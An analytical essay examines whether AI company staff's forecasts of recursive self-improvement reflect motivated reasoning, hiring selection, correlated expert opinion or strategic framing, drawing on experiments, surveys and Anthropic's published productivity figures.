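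RSI fits this pattern well. The startup Recursive Superintelligence raised its money on the forecast and can now spend it trying to make the forecast come true. As Anthropic's essay spread, the Japanese company Sakana AI opened an "RSI Lab". The talk may therefore make RSI more likely, even if the companies began it purely to raise money, but it doesn't guarantee RSI. The NASDAQ share index rose fivefold between 1995 and March 2000 on the promise of the internet, then lost 78 per cent by late 2002, according to Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*. Many of the companies vanished, although the internet later changed commerce.

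### What follows from a motive

Sceptics are right that a motive to make a statement weakens it as evidence. If a company is 90 per cent likely to predict imminent recursive self-improvement (RSI) whether or not it is imminent, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the prediction is not evidence either way. Someone who put the chance of imminent RSI at 30 per cent before hearing the prediction should still put it at 30 per cent afterwards.

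Many people lower their estimate that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is near when the person predicting it is selling something. That is correct only if companies make such predictions more often when RSI is far away. They might do so to distract from a disappointing present. Suppose a company had a 90 per cent chance of predicting RSI if progress had stalled and a 60 per cent chance if RSI were near. Its prediction should then lower an estimate of 30 per cent to 22 per cent. But Anthropic had just become the most valuable AI company when it published its essay, so it had no obvious disappointment to hide.

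A motive that all the companies share can't explain why some talk about self-improvement more than others. Google DeepMind's relative caution fits the view that this talk is marketing, since Google can fund AI from its other businesses while OpenAI and Anthropic rely on outside investors. Meta fits that view less well, because it also has a large advertising business, yet Zuckerberg was among the first to say that his company's systems were improving themselves.

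Defenders of the companies can also point out that the belief predates the companies. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) traces early writing on RSI to Yudkowsky in 2007 and 2008, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Newport says that futurists have been "peddling" the idea since the 1960s. He means this as an insult, but the idea's age is also a reason to doubt that anyone made it up for a flotation. Even so, a company might well choose to promote an old idea because it sells.

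Some people without an obvious stake also take the prospect seriously. A physics professor in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement,' this physics professor calls* (2026) described full autonomy as "the worst idea in the history of humanity". But someone can call an idea terrible without predicting that it will happen, and outsiders who get their forecasts from company essays don't provide independent evidence.

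A third reply is that warnings invite regulation, which most companies try to avoid. In its essay, Anthropic raised the possibility of an international agreement to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on a nuclear missile treaty, though Scientific American found it short on specifics. Anthropic would pause only if other leading labs in several countries did the same. Nolan thought that unlikely, and if nobody expects the others to stop, the offer carries little risk for Anthropic.

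However, sceptics make their claim impossible to disprove if they say that a company asking for rules is protecting its position and a company opposing them is protecting its profits. It would be fairer to ask whether a given set of rules would hurt the company proposing it more than its rivals.

Critics have audiences and incentives too. Marcus treats the coding gains as a victory for the hybrid approach to AI he has long recommended. Bender and colleagues put their own book at the top of their reading list for anxious people, and the show notes for *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, include the news that the book is now in a vending machine. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel has complained that academic critics prefer to focus on the latest hyped technology over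 duller ones that already hurt people. The money involved is tiny compared with a $1.4 trillion flotation, so it makes sense to discount the critics' statements less than the companies'. But a critic known for saying that AI is overhyped would also find it awkward to change position.

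## Can money or a mission change what people sincerely believe?

Money can change what people say, and experiments show that it can also change what they privately think, even when the experimenters pay them to be accurate. The effect on belief is often small. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on the staff of an AI company, so the suspicion that owning shares or having a sense of mission has inflated insiders' beliefs about RSI rests on studies of students, debaters, mortgage managers and chief executives.

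### How a wish turns into a belief

Someone offered a million dollars to believe that Paris is in Spain could not do it. People need reasons to believe something, and the psychologist Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that wishes bias how they look for them. In her account, a person who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accepts the conclusion only if she succeeds. A student who hopes to do well at university recalls more of her successes than her failures, and may come up with a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't realise that with a different hope she would have remembered different things, and might even have argued for the opposite. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity".

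The bias can begin with what people choose to look at. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease refuse a free, accurate and anonymous test, and investors look up their portfolios much more often on days when the market has risen. Bénabou and Tirole (2016) call this strategic ignorance in *Mindful Economics*. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who expected to have to persuade others that they had done well on a task overestimated their own performance. When they could look for feedback, they looked where it was more likely to be good.

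People are also harder on evidence they dislike. Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, heavy and light consumers found it equally convincing, as did women when the article described the risk as mild. Men who consumed a lot of caffeine presumably had the same prior opinions about it as women who did, so those opinions are unlikely to explain the result. In a later experiment, readers with a reason to reject a caffeine study listed fewer strengths in its methods, but they still recognised which parts of it were stronger.

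People also tend to remember doing better than they did. In one experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe, people answered four questions from an IQ test, and two months later they could earn money by recalling how they had done. They were six times as likely to think a wrong answer had been right as to make the opposite mistake. The researchers also added two questions that nobody had seen before, and 56 per cent of people "remembered" getting these right.

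Forgetting a few results can change a person's beliefs substantially. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will soon be able to run a research project alone. She then sees ten experiments on the question. Five double the odds and five halve them, so her estimate should stay at 50 per cent. If she forgets two of the disappointing ones, she ends up at 80 per cent, even though every experiment she remembers is real and she reasons correctly from them.

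Bénabou and Tirole model this by treating beliefs as a kind of asset. A person who receives news either accepts or denies it, then acts on the resulting belief until the truth comes out and she suffers the consequences of her mistakes. Accepting bad news makes her gloomy while she waits and may weaken her motivation to work, while denying it makes her eventual mistakes more harmful. In the model, people therefore deny bad news more when a mistake would do them little harm, and when they own something hard to sell that would lose value if the news were true. Knowing about her own bias helps a person only partly, because she can't reconstruct the news she has forgotten.

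Intelligence may not protect people much from self-serving beliefs either. In studies by Dan Kahan and others, people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy made fewer self-serving errors on neutral questions, but more on politically charged ones such as gun control. Clever people are presumably better at finding something wrong with a study they dislike.

### Motives assigned by lot

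An engineer who owns a lot of Anthropic stock and expects recursive self-improvement soon may have joined the company because he already expected it. Researchers have to assign motives at random to find out whether a motive changes beliefs.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues tested this with a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000 after a road accident in Texas. They gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony and randomly assigned one to play the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating a settlement, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded. The actual award was $30,560. In one version, a guess within $5,000 of it earned a $1 bonus, according to Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that the motorcyclists'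 guesses averaged almost twice the drivers'.

People who learned their side only after reading the testimony disagreed far less. It seems easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. Kunda describes a similar pattern in experiments by Philip Tetlock, where people who expected to have to justify a judgement made fewer errors, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence.

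Babcock and colleagues recruited 98 business students for the 1997 experiment. In the ordinary version, the motorcyclist's guess exceeded the driver's by about $21,800 on average, and 35 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was about $4,700, too small to tell apart from zero, and only 4 per cent failed to settle. The researchers had earlier tried telling people about the bias, but this made no difference; people expected only their opponents to be biased. An AI executive who admits to a financial interest may therefore have done little to correct for it. Writing down the best case against his own forecast might do more.

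Later results are weaker. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the lawsuit experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and again found that people settled less often when they knew their side in advance. They counted this as a successful replication, but the effect was so much smaller that one of their statistical analyses favoured no effect. Verrina (2025) ran a larger version of another well-known study of self-serving beliefs in *Upset but (almost) correct* and could not reproduce its main findings; if anything, people's beliefs leaned the other way.

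In the experiment most like owning shares, Guy Mayraz randomly assigned people to be "farmers" or "bakers" in a made-up market and asked them to forecast the price at which they would later trade. They tended to forecast prices that would benefit them, and the size of the bias varied with the money at stake, according to Bénabou and Tirole. Outside the laboratory, squatters who happened to receive legal title to their land became more supportive of free markets than neighbours who did not.

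People may also come to believe a claim because they expect to have to persuade others of it. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested Trivers's idea that people deceive themselves in order to persuade others. They gave 288 people an intelligence test and told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing other participants, face to face, that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group of four, with a prize that rewarded honest estimates. Those who expected to persuade someone put it at 62 per cent on average, and the others at 58. Leaving out one very pessimistic participant made this difference statistically insignificant, but it was bigger in a second experiment with 400 people, at 61 per cent against 54. When random errors in feedback made people privately more confident,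 listeners thought those people had done better on the test.

Competitive debaters are well practised at arguing and care a lot about winning. At their tournaments, the organisers assign them by lot to argue for or against a motion and give them fifteen minutes to prepare. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments. By the end of the fifteen minutes, before anyone had spoken, the two sides' beliefs about relevant facts had moved about 7 percentage points apart. One such fact, for a debate on free movement in the European Union, was whether more than 35 per cent of Britons in a survey had seen more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. The two sides also differed by about 6 points on which side would win the debates in other rooms, where their own skill could make no difference.

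Listening to the other side for an hour barely changed either gap, and raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters were less biased about the facts, but no less biased about the strength of their side.

These effects are small, about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies. The 7 points measure the gap between the two opposing sides. Judges at the online tournaments, who answered the same questions but did not argue a side, fell roughly in the middle, so each side had moved by about four points.

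### Bankers' houses and chief executives' options

Outside an experiment, researchers can rarely pay people to reveal what they believe, but they can look at what people do with their own money.

After the American housing crash of 2007 to 2009, an official inquiry wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions" in the years before it. If so, many of the people who packaged mortgages into securities were more worried than they admitted. Their statements at work can't show whether they were, because their jobs rewarded optimism. Their own home purchases are better evidence, because they earned no bonus for overpaying for a holiday home. A banker who privately expected a crash had a strong reason to sell, or at least to stop buying.

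*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used public records to trace the home purchases and sales of mid-level managers on the attendance list of the mortgage-packaging industry's largest conference in 2006. It compared them with lawyers who did not specialise in property and financial analysts who did not cover housebuilders. The mortgage managers failed to sell before the crash. Between 2004 and 2006 they increased their exposure to housing, mainly by buying second homes and trading up to more expensive ones. Their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the lawyers and analysts.

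Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise of the study "somewhat flimsy", since people who were gloomy about the housing market had bought homes too. People buy houses for reasons other than profit, especially just after a large bonus, but the analysts worked for similar firms and probably had good years as well, and few people need a second home. A more serious gap is that Cheng and colleagues couldn't see the managers' other investments, and some managers may have bet against housing elsewhere.

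The managers had better information about mortgages than almost anyone, and most of them seem to have been sincere but wrong, though it is less clear why. They were not assigned to the mortgage business at random, so working in it may not have caused their error. Cheng and colleagues also allow that someone who weighed the evidence fairly might have missed the bubble. In Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*, Cheng suggests asking whether bankers "got caught up in the hype". The managers' decisions about their own homes are consistent with that, but also with an honest mistake.

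The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate used a similar method on chief executives. A chief executive's salary, reputation and shares already depend on one company, so a prudent executive cashes in stock options once they become valuable. Malmendier and Tate classed those who held on too long as overconfident. Someone who only pretended to believe in the company would praise it in public but cash in the options. Because an executive might also hold on because of good private information, Malmendier and Tate checked whether holding on paid, and found that on average it did not.

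### What AI staff gain by believing

Some people at AI companies have far more at stake than anyone in the experiments. A 0.001% stake in Anthropic was worth about $9.7 million at its June valuation, and would be worth $14 million at the price the company was aiming for by November. An engineer's private opinion of RSI has almost no effect on the share price, but it may affect how she feels about her future every day. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, that effect on her feelings is enough to bias her opinion. She also loses little by being wrong, as long as she doesn't spend money she doesn't have.

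The model implies that this motive should weaken once an employee can sell her shares. Staff at a private company may have few chances to sell, but once it goes public they can act on their doubts. If their forecasts became more cautious in the year after the company went public, while research continued at the same speed, that would suggest that holding shares they couldn't sell had made them more optimistic.

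Leaders of companies that depend on investors have the same motive as the debaters. A founder who pitches every week always argues the same side. If arguing for a claim makes people believe it, staff who raise money and give interviews should be more convinced than colleagues who see the same results but never have to promote them.

Jeff Clune's startup depends entirely on self-improving AI, yet his public forecast is far more cautious than Clark's. The comparison is weak evidence, from only two people, against the simplest account of how money or a mission changes belief, in which people believe a forecast more strongly the more their company depends on it.

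Someone who gave away all her shares could still want RSI to be near, because it would mean that she was working on one of the most important projects in history and had been right to leave a university for it. Bénabou and Tirole argue in *Identity, Dignity, and Taboos* that people who have put more into a career have a stronger reason to see it as valuable, which leads them to put in still more. People also infer what they value from what they have done. A researcher who turned down a professorship to join an AI company may conclude that she must have had strong reasons. Her sacrifice is then good evidence that she believes in RSI, but it may also be part of why she does.

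Denial can spread through a company. Suppose progress is stalling and one employee notices the signs. If her colleagues ignore them and keep committing money to data centres, the eventual failure will be worse for her too, which makes the signs harder to face. Bénabou and Tirole call this "mutually assured delusion", and they expect it to spread from top managers to everyone else. They cite NASA, where investigators of the two space shuttle disasters found that managers had reinterpreted evidence of faults as acceptable. Groups should be most prone to this delusion when their members share a common fate and can't easily escape it. Employees whose wealth is in their company's stock share its fate, but good AI researchers can find work elsewhere, so the description fits them only partly.

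### Reasons to hope it isn't true

In Kunda's study, heavy caffeine consumers doubted that caffeine would hurt them. Most people don't want to be building something dangerous, so we would expect those who build AI to be similarly slow to accept that it might escape their control. Researchers also have a motive to believe that their own jobs are too hard to automate.

The most comfortable belief for an AI employee is probably that RSI is close and will go well. Motivated reasoning predicts this combination better than it predicts the warnings from Dario Amodei or from Favaro and Clark. But believing a warning can also be comfortable. An employee who thinks RSI is coming whatever he does, and that his employer is more careful than its rivals, has a good reason to have joined and to stay. Pessimism can even help people work. Bénabou and Tirole mention successful athletes who treat their past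 competitions as easy so that they keep training for the next one.

If motivated reasoning can explain optimism, doubt and fear, it is too easy to find a motive for a view after hearing it, so critics who use the theory should predict in advance who will believe what. AI companies could test such predictions on their own staff. Two engineers who joined a company a few months apart to do the same work may hold stakes of very different value, mainly because the share price rose in between. A researcher could ask many such pairs to predict privately, with a prize for accuracy, how well the next model will do on tests of research ability. If the engineers with larger stakes consistently overestimated the results more than their counterparts did, that would be good evidence of motivated belief. No AI company seems to have published a comparison like this.

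Without one, the experiments give only a rough idea of how large the bias might be. A bias the size of the debaters' would raise an unbiased forecast of 56 per cent to the 60 per cent that Clark gave, which hardly matters, but a bias like the one in the original lawsuit experiments, where one side's guesses were nearly double the other's, would matter a great deal. The bias among AI staff could be larger than the debaters' because they have had years to persuade themselves, rather than fifteen minutes, and nobody can check a forecast for 2028 yet. But they also see their models fail at real work every day, which may limit the bias, since even the people in Kunda's studies could tell strong evidence from weak.

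It helps to know when a particular person's belief began. People in the lawsuit experiment were much less biased if they read the testimony before learning which side they were on, so a forecast someone made before he had a stake in it deserves less suspicion than one he made afterwards. Owning shares in a company can't explain a belief he held before the company existed, although it may have discouraged him from giving that belief up.

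## Do AI companies attract and keep people who already believe?

Hiring choices alone can fill an AI company with believers. Interviews suggest this happens at the leading companies, but in larger surveys, people in the AI industry have given much the same forecasts as other experts.

### How hiring can raise a forecast

A hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers have all read the same papers about whether AI will soon build its own successor. They still disagree about how likely this is, because some are more hopeful by temperament or trust past trends more. Their estimates follow a bell curve with an average of 30 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of them give estimates between 20 and 40 per cent.

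Now suppose a company hires everyone whose estimate is above 40 per cent and nobody else. About 16 per cent of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation above the average, so the company gets roughly 160 recruits. They are on average 1.5 standard deviations above the overall average, which puts their average estimate at about 45 per cent. The other 840 researchers average 27 per cent. A journalist who compared the two groups would find a gap of 18 points, even though nobody had lied or reasoned badly.

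Real companies hire mainly for talent. If the company in this example picked the top 16 per cent on an overall score that correlates only weakly (0.3) with belief, its recruits' belief would average about 35 per cent.

The effect grows if the company chooses its most confident people to speak for it. In the first version of the example, the top tenth of recruits average 55 per cent, nearly double the figure for the whole field. Something similar happens when no company chooses the speakers. Grace (2015) noted in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that people who volunteered public predictions expected human-level AI sooner than people in more random surveys did.

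Departures can also hide a loss of confidence. If bad news lowered every recruit's estimate by five percentage points, and everyone who fell below 40 per cent resigned, more than half the staff would leave. Those who stayed would average about 44 per cent, only one point below the company's previous average.

### What companies look for

Anthropic puts every candidate through a culture interview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Another wrote on an anonymous workplace site that they had said they wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

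Although the question is about loyalty to the mission rather than forecasts, the interview probably favours people who expect AI to become very powerful, because someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software has little reason to accept losing everything for the sake of safety. Candidates can also learn what to say, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at AI companies. Dario Amodei has reportedly wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. If the money now attracts people who don't share the mission, Anthropic's early recruits should be more convinced about recursive self-improvement than its recent ones.

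A company needn't intend any of this. Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, modelled how managers screen applicants, applicants choose firms that suit them, and staff then learn together under a manager's direction. People prefer colleagues who share their assumptions because they trust those colleagues to "do the right thing", as Van den Steen put it in an earlier version of the paper. In his model, shared beliefs are strongest among the most important employees and survive staff turnover. If AI companies work this way, the senior staff the public hears from will agree with each other more than junior staff do.

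### Twenty-five interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Severin Field asked them how they thought AI would speed up AI research, whether they expected an intelligence explosion, and which milestones would precede it. He also asked whether their colleagues talked about it, and often what evidence would change their minds.

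Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. The academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles. But where people worked didn't determine their views. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, while a doctoral student doubted that current kinds of models could produce a groundbreaking idea. The four former company researchers had mixed views.

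Across the whole group, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen expressed some doubt about explosive growth, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, so the academics weren't simply dismissive.

Company and academic researchers work in very different cultures. All the company researchers told Field and colleagues that they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work, and some said their leaders encouraged it. A doctoral student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Universities may therefore attract and keep doubters. In the worked example, losing the believers lowers the average outside the company by only three points, because the outside group is so much larger. Pressure to sound sceptical could lower it further.

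Interviewees in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) gave three explanations for the divide: believers leave universities for AI companies, company researchers have watched their models beat expectations, and companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate. China offers a rough way to compare the first two. Interviewees who knew Chinese AI research described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, and a professor there called the country's AI companies "very application oriented". If building advanced models were enough to make people believe, Chinese developers should believe too. But Field and his co-authors had few interviewees, and Chinese companies are some months behind the American leaders, so their staff may not have seen the same results.

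The study has other weaknesses. Field and his co-authors invited 182 people, and only 25 took part. They found some of the academics by searching for papers that used phrases like "recursive self-improvement", and others through workshops on related subjects. These academics had probably thought about RSI more than most of their colleagues, so a random sample might have shown a wider divide. Field devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted the transcripts into them for the paper's charts. The sample included only seven current company researchers, so if one of them changed their mind, the group's result would move by 14 percentage points.

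### Larger surveys

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts about AI progress from 76 people in the AI industry with those of computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. The panel asks the same experts for new forecasts every month or so, and pays them more if they are accurate. Of the 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The industry group was not consistently more optimistic than the others.

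This is the best evidence against a strong selection effect, but few staff of the top AI companies took part. Only 20 of the 76 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18 per cent of the people invited and 8 per cent of those who replied. When Murphy and colleagues gave the few who replied more weight, the overall results barely changed, but weighting can't show what the people who didn't reply think. If selection mainly affects a handful of companies that aim to automate AI research, most of its effect wouldn't show up in a group that also includes staff from many other firms.

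The leaders of the top companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while the average expert on the panel gave the survey's "rapid" scenario for 2030 a 23 per cent chance. We would expect this gap if the most confident people become the public voices of their companies. Founders are also an extreme case of self-selection, since someone who thought the technology was decades away would have had little reason to start the company.

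In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared 27 people from AI companies with economists, policy specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They too found more disagreement within groups than between them. The groups differed more when asked to assume rapid AI progress. Under that assumption, the median forecast for American economic growth in the late 2040s was 5.3 per cent a year among AI company staff and policy specialists combined, compared with 3.5 per cent among economists. The survey took eight hours on average, which probably made it harder to recruit busy people from AI companies.

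People in the industry also don't all want the same future. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI professionals, about a sixth of them in industry. Those in industry differed on how soon they wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Safety researchers mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon".

### What 1,224 signatures are worth

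Field reports that in 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Colleagues see many of the same results and discuss them with each other, so the signatures should not be counted as 1,224 separate pieces of evidence.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of experts who tend to make the same mistakes gives only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the formula for the simplest case:

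*n* = *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *J* is the number of experts, *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, and *n* is the number of independent experts who would provide the same amount of information. If the signatories' errors had a correlation of only 0.1, all 1,224 would provide about as much information as ten independent experts. At 0.3, they would be equivalent to about three, and another thousand signatures would add almost nothing. Gaba similarly warns in *Question the Consensus of Experts* that ten like-minded experts may tell a business no more than two or three independent ones would.

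Nobody seems to have measured this correlation at AI companies. In one study that Broomell and Budescu cite, 13 managers and sales staff at Time magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.6. The formula needs the correlation between experts' mistakes, and 0.6 is probably too high an estimate of that, because experts also agree when they are all right.

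It also assumes that the experts' errors average out to zero, and selection breaks that assumption. In the worked example the recruits average 45 per cent whether we ask 16 of them or all 160.

Office conversation can make the correlation worse. If a researcher tells two colleagues about a worry and hears it back from both a month later, she may take it for confirmation. Nathan Lambert, who writes an AI newsletter, describes a "frenetic, competitive culture" in San Francisco that "amplifies any AI concern" in *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026). He writes that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were already very anxious a year earlier, and became more so as thousands of AI agents began to do fairly productive work around them. He quotes Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, who complained of "bandwagoning towards 'singularity soon'".

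Lambert is one observer with his own view of RSI, which he expects mostly to help sustain progress as costs rise. He also says he is very uncertain, since the companies may have seen frightening breakthroughs they haven't published. And the culture he describes hasn't made everyone agree. On a podcast he discusses, John Schulman thought AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years, while Charlie O'Neill expected this to take five to ten years.

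### Did the believers know more?

The worked example assumed that all 1,000 researchers were equally well informed. If those with estimates above 40 per cent had noticed a trend that the others had missed, the company would have hired the best-informed people in the field, and their 45 per cent would be a better estimate than 30.

Grace studied this problem in 2015, before OpenAI existed. In a collection of predictions made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI was about 18 years earlier among people working specifically on AGI than among other AI researchers. She thought selection must explain some of the gap, since optimists are more likely to enter the field "even if they are all reasonable and equally well informed". But AGI researchers might also have been too optimistic about their own projects, or have known more. She compared the shapes of the two groups' forecasts to tell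 these explanations apart, but found that all of them roughly fitted. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap of about two decades as a likely upper limit on the selection bias.

Events since then have been kind to the believers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from an organisation that gives career advice, rates company insiders as "among the most right about recent progress", though too optimistic. Other experts have often been too cautious. In late 2025 the median expert on the forecasting panel expected the best AI model to score 33 per cent on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. (It was a small test, and a reader pointed out that the model had solved only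 five problems.)

Superforecasters are useful here because researchers chose them for their accuracy, regardless of their views on AI. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they raised their forecast of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as the experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. People with no obvious reason to favour the AI companies therefore moved towards the companies' view, though they remained far from it, with a median date for AGI of 2047.

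Researchers would need to know what people believed before an AI company hired them in order to separate selection for knowledge from selection for temperament. The forecasting panel could provide a record of those beliefs, because some of its academics will presumably take jobs at AI companies. If their forecasts were already higher than their colleagues' before they moved, that would suggest selection. If the forecasts rose only afterwards, the cause could be new evidence, office culture or the motivated reasoning that a stake in the company encourages. Some of Zitong Yang's views are already on record, because he described the limits of current models to Schlak days before starting at OpenAI.

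The accuracy of employees' predictions would show whether the companies had selected for knowledge, but predicting fast progress correctly isn't enough, because any optimist would look knowledgeable while progress was fast. Someone who understood the trend should also have predicted which abilities would improve slowly.

People who turned down offers would make another good comparison, because they passed the same interviews as the people who joined but have no shares and never absorbed the culture. If they are just as confident about RSI, belief can't be what made the others accept, but if they are much less confident, belief probably played a part. A researcher would have to ask why they declined, because some may have stayed away because they believed in RSI and feared it.

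Former employees who no longer own shares could show whether belief outlasts the job. If they are still confident after several years elsewhere, neither money nor office talk is probably sustaining their belief. But people who leave aren't a random sample either, since some leave because they have stopped believing and others because they are alarmed. The clearest evidence would come from people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's new job, and whose forecasts were recorded while they still worked there.

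## How can an honest forecast be turned into hype?

Suppose that in December 2026 a researcher at an AI company puts the chance of full recursive self-improvement (RSI) at 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within ten. Her company announces that AI "could build itself within two years". She and the press officer who wrote that sentence both agree with it, but many readers will conclude that the company expects RSI by 2028. This is strategic amplification, which means promoting a sincere forecast by choosing the metric, timing, wording and audience to serve one's interests. It works even when neither money nor office culture has inflated the forecast itself.

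In this example, the company leads with the early tail of the researcher's forecast. It could also publicise only its boldest employee's forecast. Clark gave his 60 per cent forecast in his own newsletter, but Axios reported it straight after a sentence about what Anthropic was claiming, so a reader could easily take it for the company's view. Anthropic has sometimes avoided this kind of selection. In April 2026 it published a system card, a technical report on a model's abilities and risks, for its new model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had asked 18 people whether the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and only one thought so. It could have quoted only that person, but it gave the full count and added that closer questioning would probably lower it.

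A loose term can also make a forecast sound stronger. Axios, like OpenAI in its blueprint, used "recursive self-improvement" for AI that only helps speed up AI research. Readers could mistake this for AI that designs its successor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* used "RSI" without spelling it out, and Willison suggested that RSI was "their new AGI". Timing can also amplify a forecast, since a company about to sell shares gets more attention than usual.

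### What Anthropic's essay reported

Favaro and Clark's *When AI builds itself* shows how much a reader's impression of progress can depend on which numbers are quoted. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

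The essay also reports research results. In one test, Mythos Preview sped up a small model's training code by a factor of about 52, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to speed it up by a factor of four. Anthropic had also given a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with the 23 per cent that two researchers had closed in about a week.

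Favaro and Clark wrote that full recursive self-improvement had not happened. They said Claude could carry out a well-specified experiment but still lagged well behind people at choosing goals. People had chosen the problem the agents worked on and decided how to score it, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Someone who read the whole essay would get a fairly accurate picture, but its layout makes the bigger claims more prominent. The introduction gives the eightfold figure, but Favaro and Clark do not call it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain until much further down, below the chart. Their warning not to anchor on the figure of 52 appears only in a footnote. In the main text, they say that staff do not fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but that many think it now matches human code. A quotation in large type beside the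 text leaves out the disagreement and presents parity as a fact.

One of the charts shows how often Claude picked a better next step in a research session than the human did. Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time, but Anthropic explains in the text that it deliberately chose moments when the human was about to go off course. In a footnote, it reports that the models beat the human only about 20 per cent of the time at moments when the human had chosen well.

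The June essay's biggest omission concerns the speed of AI progress as a whole. In the April system card, Anthropic had estimated that a fourfold gain in staff productivity would make overall progress less than twice as fast. Its models had recently been improving faster, but it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It had also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution, and found that the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people had thought. The essay includes none of this. Tom's Hardware complained that it did not separate the gains due to AI's help from those due to computing power, data and human researchers.

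Favaro and Clark may have thought the April estimate was already out of date. "Less than twice as fast" is also compatible with their claim that AI is accelerating AI development. But a reader trying to judge how close RSI is would have learned more from that estimate than from the volume of code.

### What eight times as much code measures

Code volume is easy to count, but it rises for reasons that have little to do with research. An engineer who types nothing may still spend the day checking what Claude wrote, and a longer program isn't necessarily a better one. Some of the extra code does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a type of error. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would not have spent that much of an engineer's time on it.

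The AI safety group Redwood Research has tried to work out how much faster AI would improve if every employee worked several times faster. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI research depends on both labour and computing power for experiments, so extra labour brings diminishing returns. About a third of AI progress also comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. With computing power held fixed, this gives:

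speed of AI progress = ⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓

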